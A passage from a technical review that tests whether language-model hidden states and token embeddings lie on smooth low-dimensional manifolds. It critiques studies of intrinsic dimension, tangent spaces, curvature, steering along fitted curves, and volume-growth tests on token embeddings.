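The theorem also assumes that each layer's vectors depend only on the vectors measured at the previous layer. This holds for the image classifiers, where Schulte and Rügamer measured the whole output of each layer, but not for the last token in a language model, whose vector also depends on the vectors of all the earlier tokens.

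Suppose a sequence has two tokens, and the state of each varies independently along its own line. If attention adds the first token's state to the second's, and the lines point in different directions, the second token's states fill a plane, so their dimension rises from 1 to 2. The two states together had dimension 2 before this step and cannot have more after it, so the theorem holds for the pair but not for the last token alone. With 20 tokens, the last token's dimension is limited only by that of the whole sequence, which could be many times higher than the dimension at one position.

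The paper's appendix does not address this. Its discussion of attention covers only whether attention is Lipschitz. The proof that hidden states strictly have dimension zero treats each state as a function of the entire prompt, but by that definition the dimension never rises at any position. The comparison between layers requires treating the tokens' vectors as varying continuously, so it needs an argument that covers the earlier positions too.

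The gap is widest at the start of a network. Before the first layer, two sequences that end in the same word have nearly or exactly the same final vector, whatever came before. Wang and colleagues obtained TwoNN estimates of 0.19 and 0.18 there, and excluded the embedding layer from their analysis because repeated vectors violate the method's assumptions. After one layer, both estimates were 2.1. Part of this early rise occurs because identical vectors separate as the layer adds information from their different contexts.

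The same gap exists for vision transformers. Researchers usually measure a single summary vector, which starts out identical for every image and then collects information from the image's patches. Kapil and Upla's dimension estimates rose from nearly zero before the first block to a maximum at block 8 of 12. The gap also exists for the feed-forward outputs that Joshi and colleagues measured, because each output depends on the residual stream and not just on the previous layer's feed-forward output.

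The peak depends on how a trained model processes meaningful text, not only on access to earlier tokens. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the text, the last token had access to just as many earlier tokens, but the estimates stayed low. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect something the model has learned, though a change in the spread of variance would fit the result as well as a change in dimension would.

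### Neighbours from the same word

Osman and colleagues show how much an estimate can depend on which points count as neighbours. They built 11 datasets, each with 10,000 Wikipedia excerpts ending in a noun. One dataset used the same noun every time, another used 10,000 different nouns, and the rest used numbers in between. They applied Gride to the last hidden state in Qwen3-8B, comparing each point's distances to its k-th and (k/2)-th nearest neighbours for six values of k from 16 to 512.

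A word's vectors in different contexts usually lie closer to one another than to other words' vectors. With 100 excerpts for each of 100 nouns, the 32nd and 64th neighbours can both be other uses of the same noun. The estimate then describes how one word's vector varies with context. The 128th and 256th neighbours must belong to other nouns, so an estimate based on them describes how different words are arranged. Comparing the 64th with the 128th mixes the two. In general, the switch from one to the other begins when k equals the number of excerpts per noun. Osman and colleagues observed it there in all eight models they tested, and also with the MLE in place of Gride.

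The number of excerpts per word can change which word type has the higher dimension estimate. In ordinary text, nouns had higher estimates than prepositions at nearly every layer. But the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, or roughly 4 excerpts per noun and 230 per preposition. With k = 128, the noun estimate therefore compared different words, while the preposition estimate mostly compared uses of the same word. When the researchers used 25 words of each type and 400 excerpts per word, prepositions had the higher estimates.

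The peak in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the switch, so it does not depend on which kind of neighbour the estimator uses. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) also found that the peak's location changed little with k. A late second peak is less reliable. Osman and colleagues found a sharp one only in the dataset at the switching point. They attribute it to uses of the same word becoming less tightly clustered in the last layers. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports late peaks in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen on ordinary text, where some words occur hundreds of times and others once. The same mechanism could explain these peaks, but Osman and colleagues did not test for it in such text.

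Larger neighbourhoods make estimates steadier but less local. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) estimated the dimension around each text excerpt in Pythia, Qwen and Apertus models from its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 reference excerpts. They used a method based on the angles between neighbours instead of distance ratios. The average estimate again rose towards the middle layers, then fell or levelled off. A set of 46 mostly grammatical and surface features of an excerpt predicted 44% to 55% of the variation in the middle-layer estimates, so the differences between excerpts are not just random error.

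Domenichelli and colleagues caution that a stable estimate is not necessarily local. Their neighbourhoods each contain a fifteenth of the reference set. If the data filled a 20-dimensional ball evenly, a neighbourhood around the centre with that share of the points would reach 87% of the way to the edge.

### What a low estimate supports

The estimates rule out data spread evenly through hundreds of dimensions. Such data would give much higher values, since TwoNN gave about 42 for a 70-dimensional cube. An estimate between 10 and 20 means that, at the distance between neighbouring samples, a hidden state varies appreciably in only a few directions compared with the model's width.

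A dimension estimate does not imply that the hidden states lie in a flat space with that many dimensions. Wang and colleagues tested versions of their models that compress each layer's vectors to between 160 and 1,280 coordinates before further processing. They counted the linear directions in which the compressed vectors had more than a thousandth of the spread of the widest direction. On average across the layers, at least 99.5% of the available directions met this threshold.

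Several structures would give both a low dimension estimate and nearly full linear rank. A smooth manifold of 15 dimensions could bend through most of the space, as the curve with 20 directions does on a smaller scale. The states could also form separate clouds, one for each word, with different shapes and dimensions. Or they could vary in every direction, strongly in a few and only slightly in the hundreds of others. In that case, the local dimension would equal the full dimension of the space, and a low-dimensional manifold would be an approximation that fails at small enough distances.

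Estimates at ever smaller distances could in principle distinguish these cases. Near a smooth manifold they would level off at its dimension, while for the uneven cloud they would keep rising as the thin directions became visible. Cheng and colleagues looked for such a level stretch, which is better evidence than a single estimate. But in 20 dimensions, the 1,000th neighbour is only about 41% farther away than the first. Estimates that agree from the first neighbour to the 1,000th therefore show only that the same number of directions dominates over a narrow range of distances.

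## Direct tests of local flatness and tangent directions

Besides having a low dimension, data near a smooth manifold should lie close to the tangent space in any small enough neighbourhood, and the tangent space should turn only slightly between nearby points. Several studies provide evidence about these two properties, although most were designed to answer other questions.

### Two ways to estimate a tangent space

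The usual way to estimate tangent directions at a point is local PCA, which takes the leading principal directions of the point's nearest neighbours. Mackey and colleagues compare it with the pushforward, which uses the network's derivatives. A small change v in a token's embedding changes the hidden state at a later layer by about Jv, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state's coordinates with respect to the embedding's. The pushforward method estimates tangent directions among the embeddings, multiplies them by J, and keeps the strongest of the resulting directions as the tangent space at the later layer.

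Suppose a network maps a number θ to the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. The derivative is (−sin θ, cos θ), so at θ = 0 it gives the exact tangent direction, (0, 1), from a single point. PCA needs several points near θ = 0 to find the same direction, and many more in high dimensions.

The pushforward relies on small steps away from token embeddings, but these embeddings are separate points, so the steps lead to inputs that no text contains. The method also starts from neighbours in the embedding table, where Robinson and colleagues rejected the manifold hypothesis. Because a smooth network has a derivative at every input, the pushforward returns a flat space whether or not real hidden states lie along it. PCA on hidden states, by contrast, uses only states that occur, which matters for structures that first appear in the middle layers.

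To compare the two methods against a known answer, Mackey and colleagues trained a network of width 16 on two tasks at once: adding numbers modulo 53 (so that 50 + 5 gives 2) and reproducing a list of eight numbers, most of them zero. The network represented the numbers to be added as positions on two circles. They set one task's input to zero, varied the other, and found that the circles took up 4 dimensions and the list took up 8.

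The two tasks have different geometry. When an entry in the list grows, the part of the hidden state that represents it moves straight out from the origin, so that part lies in its own tangent space. For example, the point (3, 0) has a horizontal tangent on a ray along the horizontal axis, but a vertical tangent on a circle centred at the origin, where its projection onto the tangent is zero. Projecting a hidden state onto its tangent space should therefore keep the list and erase the sum.

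When the tangent space was computed with the pushforward, projecting onto it left the reconstruction almost intact but reduced performance on addition to chance. Projecting onto the normal space preserved addition but badly damaged the reconstruction. The pushforward worked about equally well when the input directions came from four nearest neighbours instead of the known geometry.

PCA on the hidden states themselves separated the tasks less cleanly, which Mackey and colleagues attribute to neighbours from other pieces of the space. The list produces one flat piece for each set of non-zero entries, and these pieces meet where an entry falls to zero. For example, suppose two lines cross at right angles and a point lies on one of them, 0.1 from the crossing. A neighbourhood of radius 0.2 around that point includes points on the other line up to 0.17 from the crossing, so PCA finds two directions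 of variation although the point's own line has only one.

This network is an easy case because it is wide enough to keep all 12 dimensions at right angles, and its circles are almost perfect and centred at the origin. In large language models, nobody knows the true tangent spaces, so researchers cannot measure the error of either method.

### What a curvature of 10⁻⁵ means

Mabrok estimated the dimension of hidden states in six language models, then used local PCA to measure their flatness. The first measure, "PCA curvature", is the share of a neighbourhood's variance that lies outside its leading principal directions. It was on the order of 10⁻⁵ at every layer. Mabrok concluded from this that the manifold is locally close to its tangent plane.

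A share of variance does not change if every vector doubles in length, so the overall scale of the vectors does not explain the small value. But the share depends on the size of the neighbourhood, unlike a true curvature. For points spread evenly along an arc that extends a distance r to each side on a circle of radius R, the share is about r²/(15R²). A share of 10⁻⁵ means r is about 1.2% of R. If r were half of R, the share on the same circle would be about 0.017.

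With about 1,800 states per layer, neighbourhoods are unlikely to be that small. If 1,800 points filled a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the 50 nearest the centre would reach 84% of the way to the edge. So unless the states are tightly clustered, either the surface hardly bends across the whole dataset or the small value has another cause.

One possible cause is the number of directions kept. k neighbours span at most k − 1 directions, so the remaining share falls to zero as the number kept approaches k − 1. Mabrok does not report k or the number of directions kept.

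Another possible cause is a single dominant direction. If the variance is 10 million in one direction and 1 in each of 100 others, keeping only the first leaves out about 10⁻⁵ of the total variance, even though the data spread equally in the other 100. In the last layer of the language model Pythia-410M, Bernas and colleagues found that one direction accounted for at least 70% of the variance, though they measured all the activations together rather than one neighbourhood at a time.

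Repeating the measurement on smaller neighbourhoods would help separate these explanations. On a smooth surface, halving the radius should reduce the share to about a quarter of its previous value. If noise caused the remaining variance, the share would grow instead, because the tangent variance would shrink and the noise would not.

Mabrok's second measure estimates the second fundamental form from how far the tangent plane rotates between neighbouring points. Mabrok reports that this estimate "remains bounded across all layers", but any finite set of measurements is bounded. Judging whether the values are small requires a length scale, because a rate of 0.01 radians per unit of distance is a turn of about half a degree between points 1 unit apart and 57 degrees between points 100 units apart. Planes fitted to small samples also differ by chance even when the data are perfectly flat, so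 the rotation means little without a comparison to flat data of the same sample size.

Mabrok lists places where smoothness might fail. When context settles the meaning of an ambiguous word, the hidden state may move rapidly between distant regions and create a fold or cusp. Memorised texts may form isolated clusters. A small change in the input may also change which attention head dominates, though this would be a steep change rather than a jump, because attention weights vary smoothly in these models. If such places are rare, they would barely affect a layer's median curvature.

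### Covering hidden states with flat patches

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, build a description of hidden states out of flat patches. They use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model in which each hidden state x comes from one of K regions. In region k,

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the centre of the region, and z is a list of ten numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The ten-column matrix Wₖ turns these numbers into a displacement from the centre. The last term, ε, is independent noise in each coordinate, with the same variances in all regions. Each region is therefore a cloud that can be wide in ten directions and thin in the rest. Rotating the ten columns among themselves gives the same cloud, so only the ten-dimensional space they span is meaningful, as with a tangent space.

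The researchers set the initial centres by clustering, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to maximise the probability of the observed hidden states. They trained 12 mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions for each of two layers in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each mixture on 100 million hidden states. For a new state, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from each region.

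Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme such as films. Larger mixtures had more narrow regions, though the size of this effect differed between the two models. Nearby regions often had related meanings, so several together covered a concept such as emotion. Shafran and colleagues fixed the number of directions at ten in advance, as a compromise between detail and the computation needed for training, so it is not an estimate of the local dimension.

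The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from one dictionary for the whole space. It may need many directions to cover a curved shape. When Mackey and colleagues trained one with 28 directions on their small network, it used 22 of them to cover the two circles.

Shafran and colleagues found that, on average, 75% of the sparse autoencoder directions active in a hidden state were not directly interpretable from the context, while the regions and the displacements within them were highly interpretable. The mixtures were also better than sparse autoencoders at locating where a model stores a particular piece of information, and they beat a strong supervised method on five of eight tasks. Moving a hidden state towards a region's centre steered the model's text better than sparse autoencoder directions did in most settings,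 typically scoring about twice as high for coherence and relevance to the concept.

These results show that a local description is useful, but not that the patches join into a smooth surface. The training objective does not reward neighbouring regions for lining up where they meet. Eight straight segments with their ends on a circle approximate it to within 8% of its radius, but eight segments can fit eight disconnected rods just as well. With enough regions, a mixture of Gaussian clouds can approximate almost any distribution, including one with corners, gaps or crossings.

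The angles between neighbouring patches would be better evidence. On a circle divided into eight equal segments, adjacent segments differ in direction by 45 degrees, and this angle halves each time the number of segments doubles. At the corner of a square, the angle stays at 90 degrees however short the segments are. This comparison is harder in high dimensions. On a ten-dimensional surface, going from 1,000 regions to 32,000 makes each region only about 29% narrower, so the angles would shrink by only about that much even if the surface were perfectly smooth.

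### Gradients and the tangent space

Bernas and colleagues argue that training mostly strengthens tangent directions, and they tested this on ten language models. They pooled one token's activations at one layer over the first 30% of training and used the leading principal directions of those activations as a proxy for the tangent space.

They then computed the matrix

B = Σ δⱼxⱼᵀ,

where xⱼ is the activation at position j minus the early average, and δⱼ is the error signal at the layer's output. This is the gradient that updates the layer's weights, apart from the centring. The energy of the gradient in a direction q of length 1 is ‖Bq‖². Their energy ratio divides the average energy in the tangent directions by that in an equal number of normal directions. They also drew 20 random sets of normal directions. When the tangent directions have more energy than all 20 sets, the p-value is 1/21,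 or about 0.048, the lowest the test can give.

The p-value was often at this minimum. Early in training, the energy ratio at the input to the first layer was 10.7 in EuroBERT-610m and 225 in the French model ModernCamemBERT. The effect was usually weaker late in training. In the last layer of EuroBERT-610m, for example, the ratio fell from 20.6 to 1.6. But at the input to ModernCamemBERT's first layer, it rose from 225 to 419.

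The test's design produces part of this result. B is a sum of products with the activations, so the activations contribute most to it in the directions where they vary most. If the error signals are independent of the activations and average zero, the expected energy in a direction is proportional to the variance of the activations in that direction. PCA selects the highest-variance directions, and the comparison directions come from the remaining ones.

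Suppose the activations form a Gaussian cloud in 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 100 in ten directions and 1 in the other 990. The cloud fills the whole space, so it does not lie on a low-dimensional manifold. PCA would still find the ten wide directions, the energy ratio would be about 100, and all 20 random sets would almost certainly have less energy than the PCA directions.

The same objection applies to their second test. Removing the tangent directions usually made the gradient's energy more even across directions than removing the normal directions did. This result is likely whenever the tangent directions hold most of the energy, so it is not independent evidence.

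The tests support part of the argument. Error signals could have cancelled out along the high-variance directions but mostly did not, so gradients favour the directions in which activations vary most. This result is relevant to anisotropy, but it does not establish that those directions are tangent to a manifold.

Testing a more specific prediction of the theory could answer this objection. Displacement off the tangent space shrinks with the square of the distance from the centre, so halving that distance should multiply the energy ratio by about four, provided that the error signals behave similarly at all distances. In the Gaussian cloud, the ratio would instead fall towards 1, because points very close to the centre vary about equally in every direction. Dividing the energy in each direction by the variance of the activations in that direction would also remove the built-in advantage.

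Another experiment, on token embeddings, is more circular. Bernas and colleagues found tangent directions by applying PCA to each token's positions in successive saved copies of the model, then measured how much of the movement between copies lay along these directions compared with random ones. For "to" in Pythia-1B, the early share was 129 times the random level. But the movements are differences between the same positions that determined the directions. A path of 20 independent random steps in 768 dimensions would give about 768/20, or 38, times the random level without any manifold.

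The differences between common and rare tokens are more informative. In EuroBERT-210m, the common token "of" scored 33 early in training and the rarer token "jam" scored 3.3. This suggests that a token's frequency affects how its embedding moves, but it isn't evidence that the embedding moves along a surface.

### Steering along fitted curves

In steering experiments, researchers change a model's hidden states and observe the effect on its output. If a curve through the hidden states reflects something the model uses, moving a state along the curve should produce more natural outputs than moving it in a straight line between the curve's ends.

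In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "Which day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the hidden states at layer 28 for each correct answer, then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages and a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. They did the same for months, letters and ages, using open curves for the last two.

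They then moved hidden states from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. The table shows the outputs' distance from the curve of normal outputs, summed along each path, so lower values mean more natural outputs.

| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curve was 2.8 times better than a straight line. Probability moved through the intermediate answers in order along the curve, but jumped between answers that are not neighbours along the straight line.

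Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They searched for hidden states that would make the outputs follow the normal output curve, without using the curve through the hidden states. The resulting path matched the hidden-state curve with an R² of 0.77 for days and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42 and 0.24 for a straight line.

The method also worked on a two-dimensional sheet representing positions in a grid that the model learned from its prompt. In a video model of a car in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly, while steering along a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous positions.

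This is causal evidence that the arrangement of the averages matters, but it does not show that the hidden states between them form a smooth curve. The path along the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday by construction, as would straight segments joining the same averages. In a regular heptagon, such segments are never farther than 10% of the radius from the circle through the corners. Comparing the smooth curve with the straight segments would show whether smoothness itself matters.

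Continuous quantities give better evidence about intermediate states because their intermediate values have a meaning. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched that distribution. The hidden states traced one curve as the mean increased from 300 to 700, and another as the standard deviation increased from 20 to 200.

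Moving the hidden states in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700 changed the predicted mean, but made the predictions much too spread out along the way. Moving them along a fitted curve kept the standard deviation much closer to its original value of 100.

Sarfati and colleagues also found signs of smooth bending. They trained linear classifiers to recognise hidden states for different means, and the classifiers' directions changed gradually with the mean. They could estimate the direction for a mean of 350 from the directions for other means. But a classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 worked less well on pairs of means farther along the curve, so no single direction represented the mean everywhere. These findings fit a smooth curve, though the experiment sampled the mean only in steps of 50.

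*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) used much denser data, with release dates from 1950 to 2020 for 29,503 songs, films and books. Its method looks for smooth functions of the date that can be predicted linearly from the hidden state, then finds the direction in which the model represents each function. Together, these functions and directions define a curve. In Llama 2-7b, adding vectors along this curve to the hidden states influenced which release year the model gave. However, the curve's smoothness is partly an assumption, because the method builds the curve from smooth functions and penalises sharp bends.

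### The weekday circle revisited

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, examined whether the gaps between days on the weekday circle represent anything. They used the same kind of fitted curve as Wurgaft and colleagues but changed the hidden states much earlier in the model, at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted the model with sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the effect at the end of each sentence.

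With equal steps around the circle, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. Gupta and colleagues explain that changes so close to the output affect the predictions fairly directly, while an early change can be amplified or suppressed by the layers after it. A smooth response at a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the days continuously.

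Gupta and colleagues also used the Jacobian to measure how strongly a small change at layer 2 affected layer 28. The effect was smallest at the seven days. For changes along the circle, it was 3.7 times as large between days as at the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral-7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. When they combined changes in all directions, the ratios were only 1.12 in Llama and 1.30 in Mistral, and there was almost no difference in GPT-2 XL. Earlier studies had found that hidden states from ordinary text tend to lie where small changes have little effect, so the pattern suggests that states between days are unusual. However, they caution that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of ordinary states.

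More direct evidence comes from testing inputs that might fill the gaps between days, such as times of day, since late Monday is closer to Tuesday. Stating a time moved the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Moving a state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance in another direction, associated with early and late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

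When a prompt said that a flight usually left on one day and sometimes on another, the hidden state moved towards the centre of the circle along the line for one of the days, rather than around the circle towards the other. The hidden states for these uncertain prompts therefore did not fill the gaps either.

In ordinary web text, the states for each day were widely scattered, and some appeared to lie in the gaps. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues took excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that word with each of the other six. The context mostly shifted all seven states together. Removing this shared shift reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, and the states formed seven separate clusters.

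These results do not rule out continuous curves for other concepts. Weekdays have only seven values, and Gupta and colleagues leave the same tests on continuous concepts such as colour for future work. Intermediate values of the means and release dates at least correspond to possible inputs.

The tangent of a fitted curve may differ from the directions in which the data vary. For example, the tangent at Monday of a circle fitted to the days of the week points towards Tuesday, but the hidden states for "Monday" vary mainly because their contexts differ. These hidden states may still lie near a smooth surface, but its tangent directions would then correspond to differences in context, not to the time between Monday and Tuesday.

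## The volume-growth test on token embeddings

Dimension estimators assume that the data near each point lie on a manifold. Robinson and colleagues test this assumption. Like the estimators, they count neighbours, but they look for changes in how fast the count grows with distance. On a nearly flat surface the growth rate stays constant, so an abrupt change is evidence that the data do not lie on such a surface.

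### From neighbour counts to slopes

The method grew out of Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, who used it to estimate dimension and curvature. For one token, it works as follows:

1. Compute the distance from the token to every other token in the table.
2. Sort the distances. The k-th distance is the radius r of a ball around the token that contains k others.
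3. Plot log k against log r.
4. Leave out the smallest balls, where a few tokens decide the count, and the largest, which reach into other parts of the table. For GPT-2, the 2024 study started at 10 tokens.
5. Fit straight lines to the rest of the curve and test whether the slope changes.

If tokens are spread evenly over a flat surface, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the surface's dimension. For each token, the test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a change at least as large as the observed one if the hypothesis were true.

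The whole procedure took about 12 hours per model on an ordinary desktop computer, nearly all of it spent on computing distances.

### What a change in slope means

The test has two null hypotheses. The first is that the tokens near the chosen token lie on a manifold with a large reach. The second is that they lie on a fiber bundle, a space with a second, finer set of directions attached at each point. In a long, narrow strip of paper, for example, the length is the base, and the short line across the strip at each position is a fiber. In an embedding table, the base might represent differences in meaning, and the fibers might represent noise.

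A ball that fits inside the strip is a full disc, so its area grows with slope 2. Once the ball is much wider than the strip, it can gain area only along the length, and the slope falls to 1. The first theorem in the paper generalises this. If the whole bundle has dimension m + n and the base has dimension m, the number of tokens grows like r^(m+n) up to some radius ρ. Beyond ρ, the additional tokens grow at most like (r − ρ)ᵐ. Robinson and colleagues draw three conclusions:

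- A constant slope is compatible with both hypotheses.
- A falling slope is evidence against a manifold of large reach but not against a fiber bundle.
- A rising slope is evidence against both.

The third conclusion does not quite follow, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on growth. For a point at distance 1 from the edge of a very wide, flat strip, the slope is 2 until the ball around the point touches the edge. It then falls to about 1.64 at a radius of 1.6 and climbs back to about 1.89 at a radius of 10, where the ball looks like half a disc. The slope rises even though the strip is a fiber bundle. This problem matters most in low dimensions. In 20 dimensions, a single flat edge lowers the slope by only about 0.3, which would be hard to notice.

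### The curves for "#" and "$"

The 2024 study illustrates the method with the curves for "#", "$" and "¢" in GPT-2, which each have fairly straight segments joined at visible bends, or knees. Robinson and colleagues suggest that "$" differs from other currency symbols because programming languages use it.

A later poster by Robinson and colleagues shows the three curves for distances of about 3.6 to 4.0 and counts of 10 to 1,000. A line between opposite corners of that plot would have a slope of log(1,000/10) / log(4.0/3.6), or about 44. Because the range of distances is so narrow, small shifts in distance can change the slope greatly. If a token has 10 neighbours within 3.6, 100 within 3.8 and 1,000 within 4.0, the slope is nearly constant, at 43 between the first two points and 45 between the last two. If the count reached 100 at 3.9 instead, the slope would rise from 29 to 91.

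These curves show what a knee looks like, and the poster labels parts of them as grounds for rejecting one hypothesis or the other. However, none of the three symbols is in the paper's complete list of rejected GPT-2 tokens.

### Results for four models

Robinson and colleagues applied the tests to GPT-2, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics. Token embeddings have 768 dimensions in GPT-2 and 4,096 in the others. The fiber-bundle test checks for a rise in slope at two places, one at smaller radii and one at larger radii.

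| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fiber bundle, smaller radii | Reject fiber bundle, larger radii | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 135 | 2 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for between 0.10% and 0.14% of the tokens in each vocabulary. These tokens include "chemist", "laughable" and "Disney" in GPT-2, "clojure" in Llemma and "psychotic" in Pythia. In GPT-2, 45 of the 68 tokens that fail the test can appear only at the start of a word, but this would be informative only if such tokens made up a smaller share of the whole vocabulary than of these 68.

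The medians show that the slope usually falls with distance, often by a large factor. Under a strict reading of the theorem, this would be evidence against a manifold of large reach near most tokens. The tests reject at only about one token in a thousand, presumably because they detect a change in slope only where it is abrupt enough to stand out from the scatter in the counts.

### How many rejections chance would produce

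The threshold for rejection was a p-value of 0.001. With 50,257 tokens, about 50 would fall below this by chance even if every neighbourhood were a manifold. To prevent such false rejections, Robinson and colleagues report using the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.001/50,257, the next with 0.001/50,256, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Applied this way, the correction keeps the chance of even one false rejection in a model at 0.1% or less.

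The p-values in the paper's lists look uncorrected, though. Their counts are close to what chance alone would give:

| Model | Tokens rejecting the manifold hypothesis | Expected by chance without correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68 | 50 |
| Llemma-7B | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 54 | 50 |

If the listed values were already corrected, all 195 rejections would stand, but the closeness of the counts to 0.1% of each vocabulary would be a strange coincidence. If they are uncorrected, applying the correction leaves only one rejection across the four models, "clojure" in Llemma, with a p-value of 4.3 × 10⁻⁹. The smallest value for GPT-2, 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, is just above its threshold of 2.0 × 10⁻⁸. A looser overall threshold of 0.05 per model would leave seven rejections.

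Some neighbourhoods probably do have an abrupt change in slope. Eighteen of the 195 p-values are below 0.00001, where chance would produce one or two if the p-values are accurate, and the total is about 30 more than chance would produce. This evidence supports a few dozen abrupt changes across the four models better than it supports 195, and it does not identify most of them individually.

### Other reasons for a rising slope

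A singularity is only one possible cause of a rejection. The theorem applies to radii below the reach, which Robinson and colleagues assumed to be positive but did not measure. They judged by eye from the plots which radii were small enough. If some of those radii exceed the reach, a smooth manifold can fail the test.

A circle has no singularities, yet the slope of its neighbour count rises with distance because the curve bends back towards the starting point and the ball takes in more of it. The slope is 1.0008 at a tenth of the radius, 1.10 at the radius, which is also the circle's reach, and 1.84 at 1.8 times the radius. The poster accordingly concludes that the embeddings are not samples from a "low curvature manifold", which is a more limited claim than the one in the paper's title.

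The 2024 study itself interpreted upward bends as curvature. It used the formula

volume = K rⁿ (1 − Ric r² / (6(n + 2)) + …),

where n is the dimension, K is a constant and Ric is the scalar curvature, a single number that summarises how volumes on the surface depart from those in flat space. A negative Ric makes the slope rise with r. Robinson and colleagues found negative values in all three models they studied, with medians for non-numeric tokens of −63 in GPT-2, −169 in Llemma and −5,036 in Mistral.

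These values are hard to interpret because the formula is for distances along the surface, while the study measured straight-line distances. On an ordinary sphere, area grows with straight-line distance just as it does on a flat plane, so the method would give a curvature of zero. But if many curves bend upwards, a rise in slope at one token could be an extreme case of a general pattern and not a sign of a singular point.

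Uneven density, which also biases dimension estimates, has a similar effect. Suppose tokens lie on a flat plane, but their density increases with distance r from the chosen token, in proportion to 1 + r². The slope then rises from 2 near the token to 2.67 at r = 1, where the density has doubled. A rare word at the edge of a dense cluster could produce such a curve even on a flat surface.

### What the test can miss

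Failing to reject the manifold hypothesis is least informative for Llemma, where the median dimension at smaller radii is 4,096, equal to the number of coordinates. Points that fill the entire representation space trivially form a manifold, so they pass the test.

An earlier version of the paper put this median above a million, which is impossible for a dimension in that space. Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025), in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, describe a possible cause of such steep slopes. Around the token "}", many other tokens lie at almost the same distance, about 1.2. When the ball reaches that distance, the number of tokens inside it jumps while the radius hardly changes, so the curve is nearly vertical. They found a similar pattern at most Llemma tokens, and interpret the many directions at small radii as mostly noise and model uncertainty.

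Whether Llemma's table looks low-dimensional therefore depends on the choice of radii. The 2024 study gave a median of 10.5 for its non-numeric tokens, close to the later figure of 11 for larger radii and far from 4,096. For a hypothesis about small neighbourhoods, the high medians are a more serious problem than the rejections, because they describe typical tokens. GPT-2's median of 389 is about half of its 768 coordinates, and a surface with that many dimensions may be smooth but is not much simpler than the full space.

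The test can also miss a singularity even when it is centred on one. Curry and Speranzon (2026), in *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, applied the same counting method to points in a square room with a winding corridor attached. The room has dimension 2 and the corridor has dimension 1, so they meet at a singularity. The slope there was close to 2, much as in the middle of the room, because most of the points counted were in the room. In the corridor, the slope was 1 up to a radius of about 0.3 and then rose as the ball reached the room.

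So the clearest rise occurred at a point where the corridor is locally a curve. The local hypothesis allows the neighbourhood to be as small as necessary, so it holds at that point within a radius of 0.3, although it fails at the junction at every radius. A rejected token may resemble the point on the curve, with a regular neighbourhood at radii below the knee and a different structure farther out. The hypothesis would then hold in a smaller neighbourhood, provided that enough tokens remain to support it.

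Curry and Speranzon compared the counting method with HADES, a program that detects singularities directly. HADES located the junction and the room's edges accurately, but it does not scale well to high-dimensional data. The counting method scales well to such data but locates singularities only approximately.

### Dimensions that differ between tokens

Robinson and colleagues' second argument against the manifold hypothesis is that dimension varies across the vocabulary. This argument does not depend on a change in slope at any one token. Bernas and colleagues gave the same variation as their main reason for not making the global claim.

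The strongest evidence comes from GPT-2. In the 2024 study, tokens containing a digit had a median dimension of 15.8, compared with 498 for the other tokens. Numbers, months, days of the week and compass directions formed a group with low dimensions, and most of the highest estimates were for word fragments. Sampling error is far too small to explain the thirtyfold difference, although differences in density or noise could contribute to it.

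Multiple testing is less of a problem for this argument because it rests on thousands of tokens instead of the few with the smallest p-values. The poster's dimension estimates also leave out the tokens where the test rejected the manifold hypothesis. But the argument counts only against the global claim, because the local one allows the dimension to vary between tokens. Only the test for changes in slope checks whether the data near each token are close to a single smooth surface.

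### The prediction about unstable responses

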